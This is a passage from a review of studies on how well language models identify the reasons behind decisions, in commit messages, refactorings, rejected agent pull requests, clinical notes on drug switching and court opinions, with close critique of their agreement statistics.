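"Helpful" here means that an argument is correct and supports the decision, even if it isn't the most important one. The person who made the decision may not have had it in mind. An expert answering a question online writes down only the two points that seem most useful, so the expert probably thought of some of the extra arguments too. Others are good arguments that nobody involved thought of. The ratings can't separate these cases, and Zhou and colleagues didn't ask the experts which arguments they had considered.

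The distinction hardly matters to an architect reviewing a design, since a sound argument that nobody had considered may be more useful than the ones already on the page. For a researcher studying why people decide as they do, the same argument is an error if the person never held it. This error is hard to catch because a true argument that played no part in the decision looks just like a real reason, even to a reader who knows enough to spot a false one.

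The models' arguments usually lacked the developers' experience of the particular project. For example, when developers chose Debian, a version of Linux, as the basis for a packaged application, they weighed its technical merits and also the time they would lose in adapting code from the systems they already used. A model can easily argue for a good decision from general knowledge, but it cannot easily infer the local circumstances that may have decided the choice.

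An extra reason is easier to handle when the model has to point to the sentence that states it, because the reader can open the thread and check. Errors still occur, as Argus's false needs show, but readers can find them.

### Recovering a decision from the code change

Models can also leave out the reason for a decision. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (Karan, Dhar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 30 commits. Each model received a commit's message and diff and was asked for the design decision behind it, which developers had already described in the project's issue tracker. One researcher reviewed the output of the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. Without examples in the prompt, about two thirds of its answers were 2 to 10 times as long as the developers' descriptions. Most included code-level details, and many described what had changed without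 explaining why.

Developers of Hadoop, a system for processing data across many computers, decided to move a calculation out of the code that handles the machines' regular status signals because it was holding a lock there. Gemini listed the classes involved but omitted the lock problem. Giving the model examples of earlier decisions shortened about half of the overlong answers to roughly the right length, but the reasons were still missing.

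Karan and colleagues attribute this to the input, since a diff shows the change but the reason usually lies elsewhere. Sun and colleagues' count of where needs appear supports this explanation. The request may also matter, because Zhou and colleagues asked explicitly for reasons and got too many, whereas these models were asked to describe a decision. The evidence is limited to 30 hand-picked commits and a single reviewer, but it does show a weakness of automatic scoring. All four models scored above 0.81 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, even though many of the best model's answers lacked the reason.

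### Judging whether a message explains why

A related task is to judge whether a commit message gives a reason at all, without identifying the reason. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew 200 Python and 200 Java commits from a public collection. For each commit, developers rated the original message and machine-generated ones on "What", how well the message describes the change, and "Why", how well it explains the reason. Four models then rated the same messages. When the models were given worked examples and told to reason step by step, their ratings correlated strongly with the developers' ratings, and much more closely than the usual measures of word overlap with the original message did.

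Wan and colleagues found similar agreement when they built *CommitSuite*. Kappa between the model and human annotators was 0.849, slightly above the 0.817 between the humans.

These results are far better than Argus's, but the task is easier in several ways. The judge reads one short text and does not have to search threads, work out which of several problems a change was meant to solve, or decide whether a remark concerns this change or an earlier one. A message counts as containing a reason if it has a single explanatory clause, so two judges can agree that a reason is present while disagreeing about which sentence contains it, or whether it is a goal or a need. Such disagreements lowered the kappa for the Linux sentences.

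A "Why" score is useful for finding poorly documented changes or comparing tools that write commit messages, but it can't replace a label for the reason itself. The judge can assess whether a message gives an explanation that fits the code, but not whether the developer acted on that explanation. A message with an invented reason could therefore score as well as one that gives the real reason.

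## Inferring reasons that were not written down

When no document states the reason for a change, an annotator has to infer it from what the change did, what people said about it, or how it turned out. Nobody can check the resulting label against a written statement of the reason.

A code change is often consistent with several reasons. A developer might move a function from one file to another to reuse it elsewhere, to hand it to the team that maintains that part of the program, or to prepare for a feature that nobody has started, and the diff would be the same in each case. *CoRaCMG* (2025) describes a tool that gives a language model similar earlier commits as examples for writing commit messages. Some of the tool's errors came from the diff rather than the model, because the diff didn't contain enough information to recover the purpose. In other cases, the model copied the purpose of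 an earlier commit that had a similar diff but was made for a different reason.

### Why developers refactor

A bug fix at least shows which behaviour the developer wanted to change, whereas a refactoring gives no such clue because it leaves the program's behaviour as it was.

*What Were You Thinking?* (Robredo, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) used models to name the reasons for 385 refactorings, sampled from more than 13 million in open-source Java projects. The models received the type of refactoring, an automatic description of it, the commit message and the diff of the affected file. One model, Marco-o1, named the reason. Two others checked its answer, and a fourth decided when those two disagreed. The researchers used only open models, partly because of cost.

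In an earlier survey, Silva and colleagues asked developers why they had refactored their code, which produced 44 reasons covering 12 types of refactoring. Robredo and colleagues paired the models' reasons with the survey's reasons for the same type to see whether they matched. Two human reviewers judged 198 of the 758 pairs, with a third settling disagreements, and a model judged the same pairs.

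| | Reviewers: match | Reviewers: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: match** | 97 | 34 | 131 |
| **Model: no match** | 8 | 59 | 67 |
| **Total** | 105 | 93 | 198 |

The model and the reviewers gave the same verdict on 156 pairs (79%, rounded to 80% in the paper's abstract), with a kappa of 0.57. This percentage measures agreement about whether two reasons match, not the share of the models' reasons that reviewers accepted.

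The reviewers judged 105 of the 198 pairs (53%) to be matches. The paper also gives this share as 49%, which counts only the matches that the model recognised too, and as 47%, which is the share of pairs that did not match. In 44 of the 93 non-matches, the model's reason extended the developer's, and in the other 49 the two were unrelated. The model was more lenient than the reviewers, and its verdicts alone would have given a match rate of 66%.

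Even the 53% is not an accuracy rate, because the two reasons in a pair concern the same type of refactoring but not the same change. There were 758 pairs and at most 385 model reasons, so many of the models' reasons must have been paired with several developers' reasons, and even a correct one could not be expected to match them all. The results by type show this effect. The survey lists one reason for Pull Up Method, which moves identical methods from several classes into their shared parent, and 8 of 9 pairs matched. It lists five for Move Method, which moves a method to the class that uses it most, and 6 of 34 pairs matched. Robredo and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' weak grasp of a program's overall design. They may be partly right, since the number of listed reasons doesn't explain all the variation. Extract Method has eleven listed reasons, yet 30 of its 55 pairs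 matched.

They also read the 42 pairs on which the model and the reviewers disagreed, and sorted them into five kinds.

| Difference in | Human reason | Model's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Concerns attributes, classes or packages | Concerns a single method |
| Scope | Reorganising modules | An isolated change |
| Time | Future needs, such as extending the program | Present needs, such as current tests |
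| Purpose | Structure, such as clarity or visibility | Function, such as ease of testing |
| Meaning | What the code should express, such as which part owns what | Tidier classes or syntax |

If a team moves a class as one step in splitting a program into separate modules, a model that sees only one file's diff will probably say the move makes the class easier to find. The developers in the survey knew their projects, while the models had only one file and a message, so the pattern may come from the input as much as from the models' ability. The researchers suggest giving models information about the whole project, which would test this.

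The researchers treat the 49 unrelated reasons as possible new motivations that the survey had missed, but wrong guesses would look the same. The models gave a reason for all 385 refactorings, and none of the researchers' 14 categories of answers is for reasons that can't be determined. In 200 cases the reason was either clearer code or simpler code with less repetition. Both are true of nearly any refactoring, so a model that can't tell the real reason would naturally give one of them, though developers may in fact refactor mainly for these reasons.

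Models also have difficulty noticing when a stated purpose doesn't fit the code. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a test of this ability, includes a commit to the database Apache Doris whose stated purpose is to count written bytes more accurately, but whose diff only removes a debugging line. Under every prompting method, the models accepted the message, reasoning that the removed line could have made the count return 0. Their argument isn't absurd, and such mismatches are hard to detect because a reader can, with a little ingenuity, connect almost any change to almost any purpose.

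### Why maintainers reject a pull request

Many maintainers close pull requests on GitHub without giving a reason, so it can be harder than it looks to infer why one was rejected, even though it has an outcome and usually a page for discussion. AI coding agents now submit pull requests in large numbers, and several groups have read rejected ones by hand to learn what went wrong.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of 600 rejected pull requests written by five agents. Two people separately labelled the main reason each of the first 50 was rejected and reached a kappa of only 0.55. They discussed every disagreement, refined the categories and labelled 50 more, after which kappa was 0.91 across all 100. Because that figure includes the 50 they had already discussed, their agreement on unfamiliar pull requests may have been lower. Each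 then labelled 250 of the remaining 500 alone.

Their most common reason was "abandoned/not reviewed", with 228 cases. It applies when no person had any meaningful interaction with the pull request before it closed. The maintainers may have stayed away because they lacked time or distrusted agents, among other possible reasons, and the label doesn't distinguish between these. It also overlaps with other labels. If the automatic tests failed and nobody commented, an annotator could choose either "abandoned" or "CI/test failure", the most common technical label, with 99 cases. Choosing "CI/test failure" would mean inferring from the outcome that the failed tests led to the decision.

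Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 717 pull requests and used the label "unknown" when the case was ambiguous or when comments, test results and the circumstances of closing gave no reliable sign of the reason. Of the 353 rejected pull requests, 126 showed a clear failure by the agent, 110 were closed for workflow reasons such as duplication, and 117 were unknown. A third of the rejections therefore had no identifiable reason, even though the researchers had already removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed. They also labelled 20 of the 364 merged pull requests unknown, but there the label concerned how far people had been involved.

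Other researchers found that reasons went unwritten even more often. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, studied 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked only at bug fixes. Nakashima and colleagues reused the categories from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), which covers only Claude Code.

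| Source | Rejected pull requests | No reason found |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | 92 | 64% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654 | 68% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 still accessible | 41%, labelled "abandoned/not reviewed" |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% |

Much of the variation in the share of unexplained rejections comes from the rules for what counts as a reason. Abujadallah and colleagues counted "inactivity" as a reason when a pull request was closed automatically for lack of activity. If they had counted those 53 cases as unexplained, the unexplained share would have been 67%. Human developers' pull requests are also often rejected without explanation: 62% of those rejected in the sample of Nakashima and colleagues had none, compared with 69% of agents'.

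Agreement between human annotators varies just as widely. Abujadallah and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.61 and had to send 93 of their 306 cases to a third person. Annotators in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) reached 0.74 on why pull requests stall, and those in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reached 0.94 on why maintainers reject security-related ones.

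A high kappa may partly reflect how easy it is to recognise that a thread contains no explanation. For example, two annotators might label 100 rejected pull requests, 68 of them without any explanation. If they always agree on those 68 but agree on only 60% of the other 32, which are spread evenly over five reasons, their raw agreement is 87% and their kappa is 0.75. On the 32 alone, kappa is 0.5. Anyone measuring how well people infer reasons should calculate agreement on those cases separately.

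### When 88% accuracy misses most rejections

The same arithmetic applies to models. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied changes to the configuration files from which tools set up servers, networks and access rights. They needed reasons for 38,262 pull requests that had closed without merging. Their codebook has seven:

- a maintainer rejected it
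- its author discarded it
- another pull request superseded it
- it was a duplicate
- it was abandoned
- nobody intended to merge it (someone may open one only to try something out)
- unclear

GPT-6 Luna supplied the labels, and Claude Haiku 5.5 independently labelled everything as a check. Both models received each pull request's description and timeline of events, with participants' names replaced by their roles. They agreed on 93% of rejection reasons. On a held-out test set, where two people had agreed with a kappa of 0.95, GPT-6 Luna chose the correct reason 92% of the time.

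The researchers then audited the labels they planned to use. One of them coded 480 pull requests without seeing the models' answers, 240 for the type of change and 240 for the rejection reason. Half were cases where the models disagreed, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full collection. The rejection-reason labels were 88% accurate. But even when the two models agreed, they had marked most of the maintainers' rejections "unclear", along with most of the pull requests that nobody intended to merge.

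Both findings can be true because the collection is mostly easy cases. Bots that do routine work, such as updating software a project depends on, opened more than half of the refused pull requests. Most of those requests were closed because a newer update replaced them, which the timeline shows clearly. The table compares the shares based on GPT-6 Luna's labels with the shares after correcting for the errors found in the audit.

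| Reason | Human authors: model | Human authors: corrected | Bots: model | Bots: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded | 14.1% | 12.8% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Not intended to merge | 5.3% | 28.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rejected by a maintainer | 4.2% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Unclear | 64.0% | 41.9% | 23.8% | 23.8% |

Across all four groups of authors (people, bots, agents that open pull requests openly, and agents whose work developers submit under their own names), the corrected shares imply that maintainers rejected only about 3% of the refused pull requests. A model that missed all of these would lose three points of accuracy. Pull requests that nobody intended to merge make up about 11%, but the model found about 2%, and this nine-point shortfall accounts for roughly three quarters of the 12% error rate. These figures are rough because the 28.7% estimate has a confidence interval from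 14.5% to 42.9%, and the audit contained only 19 rejections by maintainers.

In the row for maintainers' rejections, the model's total is close to the true number, but that is weak evidence that the individual labels are correct. If the model missed most of the real rejections and still reached a similar total, it must have given that label to other pull requests by mistake. Nineteen cases are too few to establish this.

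Agreement between the two models did not reveal their errors. Barrak and colleagues used models from different companies to reduce shared errors (mistakes that several models make on the same item), but still found such errors. They therefore never compare the models' raw shares between groups, and use the audit to correct those shares statistically.

It is uncertain why the models answered "unclear". Maintainers rarely write "I reject this". They write something like "went a different way", a comment that Abujadallah and colleagues quote, or they close the page after an inconclusive exchange. A human coder may infer the decision from such hints, while a model following a strict codebook may need an explicit statement. This error is the opposite of the one in the refactoring study, where the models gave a reason for everything.

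### What reviewers' comments are about

Review comments can also reveal the reason, because they record what people objected to. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to sort 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests into 12 themes, such as testing, security, documentation and style. The model's labels matched the human labels on 78.63% of a set of 571 comments, with a kappa of 0.73. One person did most of the human labelling, so there is no human–human agreement to compare this with.

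A larger model did better on a similar task. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), GPT-5.1 labelled the nature, type and civility of review comments and reached a kappa of 0.86 to 1.0 with human annotators on 200 of them. The categories differ, so the model may not be the only reason for the gap. Both results are good, which makes sense because the annotator has the text it must classify.

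The main theme of a pull request's comments isn't enough to establish why it was rejected. Haider and Zimmermann compared 483 rejected pull requests with 2,035 accepted ones. Security was the main theme in 5.6% of the rejected ones (27 pull requests) and 3.1% of the accepted ones, and they conclude that security problems, along with testing and build configuration, are more likely to block a merge. But the model had picked the wrong main theme for about a fifth of the pull requests it was tested on. Even if every label were correct, a maintainer might comment on a security flaw and then close the pull request because a colleague had already fixed the same bug. Accepted pull requests contain security comments too, so we can't infer what decided the outcome from the comment alone.

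### Is "unclear" a failure?

When a model marks a reason as "unclear", the label is correct if a careful person reading the same record finds no reason either. In that case, any more specific answer would be a guess. If the person does find a reason, the model has failed to identify it. A researcher can only tell these cases apart by having someone read a sample of the items that the model marked unclear.

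By this standard, many of the models' "unclear" labels in the infrastructure study were right. For pull requests that agents had submitted openly, GPT-6 Luna marked 77.8% unclear, and the corrected share was 75.4%. The researchers also reviewed 60 refused agent pull requests by hand, chosen from the kinds of change that maintainers merged less often, and could not find out why 27 had been closed. The model did much worse on pull requests by human authors, marking 64.0% unclear when the corrected share was 41.9%, so at least a third of its "unclear" labels there were wrong.

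The difficulty of the cases is a poor defence of the models here, because the two people who coded the infrastructure test set agreed almost perfectly on rejection reasons. In general, though, a departure from the human label need not be an error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers texts from political science, reports that models and people disagree mostly on texts that also divide people.

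Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses "unclear" well. On the pull requests openly submitted by agents, a program that always answered "unclear" would be right about 75% of the time. How many of the human-identified reasons the model also found, and how often it named a reason where people found none, are more informative. The refactoring study lacks the second number because neither the models nor the categories allowed for an unknown reason.

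The codebook can help by splitting the "unclear" label in two. Nakashima and colleagues use "unknown" when there is no feedback and "not sure" when the comments allow several readings. Only eight of their 654 pull requests were "not sure", so frequent use of that label by a model would suggest a problem with the model or the definitions. A single "unclear" category mixes these cases with pull requests that have no feedback.

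Nakashima and colleagues also suggest filtering out unexplained pull requests before analysis, using rules that need no model. One rule removes pull requests closed by their own author within seven days. Another removes those closed within 45 days if the person who closed them left no comment. The rules are only moderately accurate. Their macro-averaged F1 (the average of the F1 scores for explained and unexplained cases) is 69% for the first and 66% for the second. The first probably also removes many experiments that nobody intended to merge, since their authors tend to close them quickly.

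Better filtering rules wouldn't solve a deeper problem, which is that maintainers don't stay silent at random. It is easier to write "duplicate of an earlier request" than to tell a contributor that you don't trust the work, so the reasons people write down are probably not a representative sample of the reasons they had. Of the 545 agent pull requests that Nakashima and colleagues read, one was explicitly rejected for lack of confidence in AI-generated code. Some of the 376 closed without feedback may have been rejected for the same reason, but only the maintainers could say how many.

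## Reasons in medical notes and court opinions

Doctors have to keep notes and judges have to explain their rulings, whereas a maintainer can close a pull request without giving a reason. A doctor who takes a patient off a drug may write "stopped, caused nausea", and an annotator only has to find the phrase and categorize it. The opinion explaining a judge's ruling consists almost entirely of reasons, but an annotator still has to interpret it to identify the kind of reasoning used, because a judge can follow a method without naming it.

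### Why patients change drugs

In *Understanding contraceptive switching rationales from real world clinical notes*, Miao, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied why patients switch from one contraceptive to another, such as from a pill to an implant. They collected 1,964 notes from such switches at the University of California, San Francisco, and asked GPT-4 which method the patient had stopped, which one replaced it, and why. A clinical reviewer checked the model's answers against 93 of the notes. The reviewer judged the reason accurate in 91.4% of them and found a hallucination, meaning information that could not be derived from the note, in two (2.2%).

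These figures come from one person who assessed the model's answers without first writing down a reason independently, which makes it easier to accept a plausible answer. They also seem to include notes where the right answer was that no reason appeared. In the whole collection, 1,136 of the 1,964 notes contained no relevant reason. If the 93 notes were similar, about 54 of them contained none, and all eight errors could have been in the other 39. Accuracy on notes that do give a reason might then be as low as 79%.

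Irregular bleeding, forgetting to take a daily pill and "desire to switch contraceptives" were among the most common topics in the extracted reasons. The last only restates the decision, so an extracted phrase can be faithful to the note without explaining the decision.

Miao, Binvignat and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting TNFi switching reasons and trajectories from real-world data*, studied why patients switch between TNF inhibitors, a class of drugs for autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and inflammatory bowel disease. They found 3,104 switches among 2,112 patients. GPT-4 chose the reason from a list: adverse event, lack of efficacy, insurance or cost, drug resistance, patient preference, other, or not available. Its choices had an F1 of 0.83 against one physician's labels on 146 notes.

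GPT-4 found no reason in 59% of the notes. If the physician found none in a similar share of the 146 notes, and the score counts those notes, a program that always answered "not available" would score about 0.59. Some of the missing reasons may have been in other documents, because the researchers kept only the last note from each visit. Where the model found a reason, it was lack of efficacy in 56.9% of cases, an adverse event in 13.5%, and insurance or cost in 10.8%.

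Both studies used 2023 versions of GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Newer models may classify better, but they can't identify reasons that are missing from the text.

### Who decided to stop

The most careful of the medical studies, *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues, 2026), used purchase records to find patients who had bought a diabetes drug or a statin, which lowers cholesterol, and then did not buy the same drug again for a year. The researchers had 24,040 notes for the diabetes group and 27,290 for the statin group. Llama 3.1-70B, a 2024 model that ran on the researchers' own computers, extracted any phrase about stopping the drug. It then assigned the reason to one of seven categories and labelled the person who had stopped the treatment as the doctor, the patient or unspecified. The researchers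 used GPT-4o only to repeat the classification of reasons, because they did not want to send longer passages to an outside company.

The model found a reason tied to the right drug in only 625 diabetes notes (2.6%) and 233 statin notes (0.9%). Two medical experts reviewed 100 cases from each group. Both models had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.84 on the reason. Llama's kappas are more informative because they can be compared with the experts' agreement with each other.

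| Question | Drug group | Llama and first expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did treatment stop? | Diabetes drugs | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| | Statins | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Who stopped it? | Diabetes drugs | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| | Statins | 0.45 | 0.65 |

In three of the four rows, the model agreed with the expert almost exactly as well as the other expert did. The exception was identifying who stopped the statins, where the F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.78 for diabetes drugs. Šuvalov and colleagues attribute this to how Estonian doctors write. Notes often contain phrases with no subject, such as "statins - stopped", which account for a disproportionate share of the errors. The notes are also written from the doctor's point of view, which makes it harder to tell whose action a sentence describes. The study's design may also have contributed, because the model judged who had decided from the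 extracted phrase alone, about 78 characters on average, and could not use a sentence elsewhere in the note that named the person.

This weakness affects the study's finding that patients usually made the decision when the reason was side effects, while doctors usually made it when the drug had become unsafe for the patient. The pattern is plausible, but for statins it depends on labels that match an expert's only 67% of the time.

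GPT-4o's measured agreement also depended on which expert it was compared with. On the reasons for stopping statins, its kappa was 0.59 with the first expert and 0.85 with the second, so using only one expert would have produced either a mediocre or an excellent result.

Some of the "written" reasons also involved inference. Many notes describe a bad experience, such as diarrhoea, without connecting it to the end of treatment. The researchers counted the complaint as the reason because purchase records showed that the patient had stopped. They acknowledge that some of these symptoms may have been coincidental. The software tool Argus often got such links wrong, but here the codebook requires annotators to make them.

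The Estonian researchers also checked for missed reasons, which matters because so few notes contain any. For each drug group, an expert read 100 notes in which the model had found no reason, and none gave a reason for stopping the relevant drug. But zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. In the diabetes group, 3% of the remaining notes would be about 700 missed cases, more than the 625 the model found.

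### Whose account a note gives

A clinical note records what the patient said or what the doctor concluded. A patient who stopped taking a drug because of its price may find it easier to mention sore muscles, and even a model that extracted reasons perfectly would recover only the reason in the note.

Models can also read the reasons patients give online. In *AskGLP1*, Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Luna, a current model, to analyse Reddit posts and reviews on the health site WebMD about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. From each post or review, the model extracted the side effects the writer reported and their purposes for taking the drug. A purpose counted only if the writer explicitly linked it to the drug, as in "started Zepbound to lose weight", so the prompt excluded remarks such as "I have 60 pounds to lose".

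On Reddit, the model found side effects with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.78. For purposes, recall was 0.83 but precision only 0.58, mainly because the model kept extracting goals that the rule excluded, about half of them weight goals. The two human annotators did no better on purposes, agreeing with an F1 of 0.21 before they settled their disagreements, against 0.65 for side effects. They differed on whether inferred goals and outcomes counted as stated reasons. The sample contained only 28 purposes, so the model's true precision for them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.81.

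In context, "I have 60 pounds to lose" is a fairly good clue to why someone takes a weight-loss drug. But the annotators had to mark only what the writer had linked to the drug, even when they could reasonably infer more. This was difficult for both the annotators and the model. On WebMD, where people review a particular drug, the model's precision rose to 0.87 and human agreement to 0.54.

Studies sometimes validate only the easier labels but report the harder ones too. *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes* (Varma, Murugadoss and colleagues, 2026) also examines GLP-1 drugs, using the records of more than 550,000 American patients and a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. It reports that the main reasons for interrupting treatment were insurance and cost, pauses around surgery, and stomach problems. Two physicians checked 315 of the model's extractions and found that it correctly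 identified whether a patient was taking the drug in 88.2% of cases. They did not check the reasons, so the ranking's error rate is unknown.

### Formal and grand reasoning

Judges often have to decide what a law means. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable under an import tax law. Legal historians distinguish two broad approaches to such questions, which Karl Llewellyn called formal and grand. A judge reasoning formally treats the law as a closed system of rules and leaves the social and economic consequences to the legislature. A judge reasoning in the grand style treats the law as unfinished and looks for a decision with sensible consequences. In the tomato case, a formal judge might consult the definition of the word, while a grand judge might ask what the tax was for.

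Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, had four senior law students label 2,748 paragraphs from historical Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or neither. The students developed the codebook over a semester, measuring agreement every week and discussing the paragraphs they disagreed on most. Agreement improved after they received a chart that broke the choice of label into a series of questions, but Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.63, just below the minimum at which Krippendorff would keep the data.

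The researchers gave GPT-4 the codebook as definitions, as the students' examples, or as the steps of the chart. They compared GPT-4 with smaller models trained on three quarters of the labelled paragraphs. The best of these was LEGAL-BERT, an older kind of language model built from legal texts. The table gives F1 for each label.

| Model | Formal | Grand | Neither | Average of the three | Published average |
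|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, definitions | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, examples | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, steps of the chart | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| LEGAL-BERT | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The published averages for GPT-4 are lower than the averages calculated from its scores on the three labels, possibly because the scoring program treated answers outside those labels as extra categories, each with a score of zero. This affects the paper's argument that GPT-4 falls further behind LEGAL-BERT as the task gets harder. The published gap between the two models is 0.36 on the simpler task of recognising whether a paragraph interprets a law at all and 0.48 on the three-way task. Calculated from the individual labels, the gap is about 0.24 on both.

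GPT-4 still did badly when given the definitions. It reported formal or grand reasoning in 58% of the paragraphs that the students had labelled "neither". It was right on about half of all paragraphs, while always answering "neither" would have been right on 68%.

Thalken and colleagues attribute the gap to the nature of the task. Models do well when a label is associated with familiar word patterns, as political affiliation is. Legal reasoning requires an annotator to understand an abstract concept and have the specialist knowledge to recognise it in an incomplete passage. The researchers concede that better prompts might have raised GPT-4's scores, since they kept to the wording the students used.

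The comparison also favoured LEGAL-BERT because it could learn the students' unwritten habits from about 2,000 labelled paragraphs, while GPT-4 had only the codebook. The students must have come to share many such habits over months of discussion. The gap therefore partly reflects how much of their method was unwritten, and it would probably have been smaller if a new law student had replaced GPT-4.

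The trained model's labels for opinions from 1870 to 2014 were good enough to show a long-term trend. In these labels, formal reasoning declines after 1905, grand reasoning rises markedly in 1937, and formal reasoning returns in the 1980s. This broadly matches the historians' account.

### Newer models on court opinions

Models have since come much closer to human readers. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent, and wrote 14 questions about the views behind an opinion. One asks whether it follows strict rules or considers real-world consequences, which is close to the distinction between formal and grand. Each question has two opposing answers and an "Unknown/Hard to Say" option. Three annotators with legal training answered all 14 questions for each of the 220 opinions, each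 spending more than an hour per case. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of answers on average, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.474.

Ten models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, agreed with the annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators agreed most on five questions, including the one about rules and consequences. On those five, they agreed with each other 76% to 81% of the time, and the models agreed with them 75% to 79% of the time on average. On whether the law should favour formal or substantive equality, the annotators agreed with each other only 51% of the time, and the models agreed with them 48% of the time.

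Having the models read both opinions in a case together, as the annotators had, was an easy way to improve their agreement with people. All ten agreed less when they read each opinion separately.

For most models, the most common disagreement was answering "hard to say" where a person had picked a side, even though the prompt instructed them not to do so merely because the evidence was implicit. For GPT-5.6-Sol and the two Claude models, it was choosing the opposite side. Zheng and colleagues consider "hard to say" errors mild. That is fair for a single opinion, but a model that withholds judgement more often on one side of a question will distort the totals, as happened with the "unclear" labels for rejected pull requests.

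These results don't show that models can now do what GPT-4 could not in 2023. The annotators judged whole opinions instead of single paragraphs, which leaves less ambiguity about context. The cases are also recent and famous. When the researchers gave the models only the facts and the legal question, and told them not to use the actual outcome, the models' answers matched the Court's ruling in 91% of cases, which the researchers attribute to memory. Models that remember a ruling may also remember commentary on its reasoning, which they could rely on less for an obscure court.

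Work on other courts helps to fill that gap, though some of it uses models trained on expert labels. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) covers 272 decisions of two Czech supreme courts, in which experts labelled 9,183 paragraphs with eight types of argument. The best models, adapted to Czech legal text and trained on these labels, reached a balanced F1 of 77.5% on the type of argument and 83.8% on whether a whole decision was formalistic. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) applies a finer codebook to decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court and tests four language models on it. Its annotators recorded their reasons in borderline cases, so when a model disagrees with them, readers can check whether they had considered its answer.

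### When a model writes the legal reasoning

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason its way to a ruling. Three law students and three models then rated its reasoning in 22 cases, using the court's own reasoning as the standard. Because nobody labelled the judges' reasons, the study is evidence about models as raters of reasoning, and only indirectly about models as annotators of human reasons.

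The model judges agreed with each other more than the students did on how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had covered each step of the argument (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a pattern of their own and can't replace human raters.

The students' alpha of 0.09 understates their agreement because nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and kappa is similarly low when one label dominates. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. But the narrow range of their ratings also limits how well any judge could correlate with them. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of a single student's rating, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48. On that rough estimate, the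 best model's correlation of 0.33 is moderate, and the students' scores are too noisy to show how far the models went wrong.

In one case, the court accepted that Turkish prisons could restrict printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, partly because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's argument had the standard legal structure but overlooked this practical point. The models that proposed reasons for software design decisions made similar omissions.

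### What the comparison supports

Limited evidence suggests that models are better at finding written reasons than at interpreting unwritten ones. The best evidence comes from comparisons within single studies, where the texts and the model stay the same. Llama matched the Estonian experts on why patients stopped taking statins but not on who had decided, which the notes often left open. GPT-6 Luna found side effects on Reddit much more precisely than purposes. Both comparisons rest on small samples, though, and for diabetes drugs Llama did equally well on why patients stopped and who had decided.

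The comparison between medicine and law is weaker. The medical experts' kappas of 0.64 to 0.71 are barely higher than the law students' alpha of 0.63, so the doctors' notes were not much easier for people to label. The poor legal result comes from GPT-4 in 2023, and the newer models that did well read whole opinions and answered different questions. Scores from different studies, such as 0.83 and 0.70, cannot be ranked because the codebooks range from three labels to 14 separate questions and the measures differ. The measures include a reviewer's approval of the model's answer, F1 against one physician, F1 averaged over labels, and the percentage of matching answers.

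Sorting labels by whether an annotator can settle them by pointing to words in the text is more useful than sorting them by field. An annotator can do this for "stopped because of nausea" in a hospital note or a judge's explicit appeal to a dictionary, but often can't for who stopped a patient's statins or whether an opinion as a whole is formal. When annotators can't settle a label this way, a researcher needs at least two trained people to label the same items before scoring any model.

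## Reliance on surface cues rather than intent

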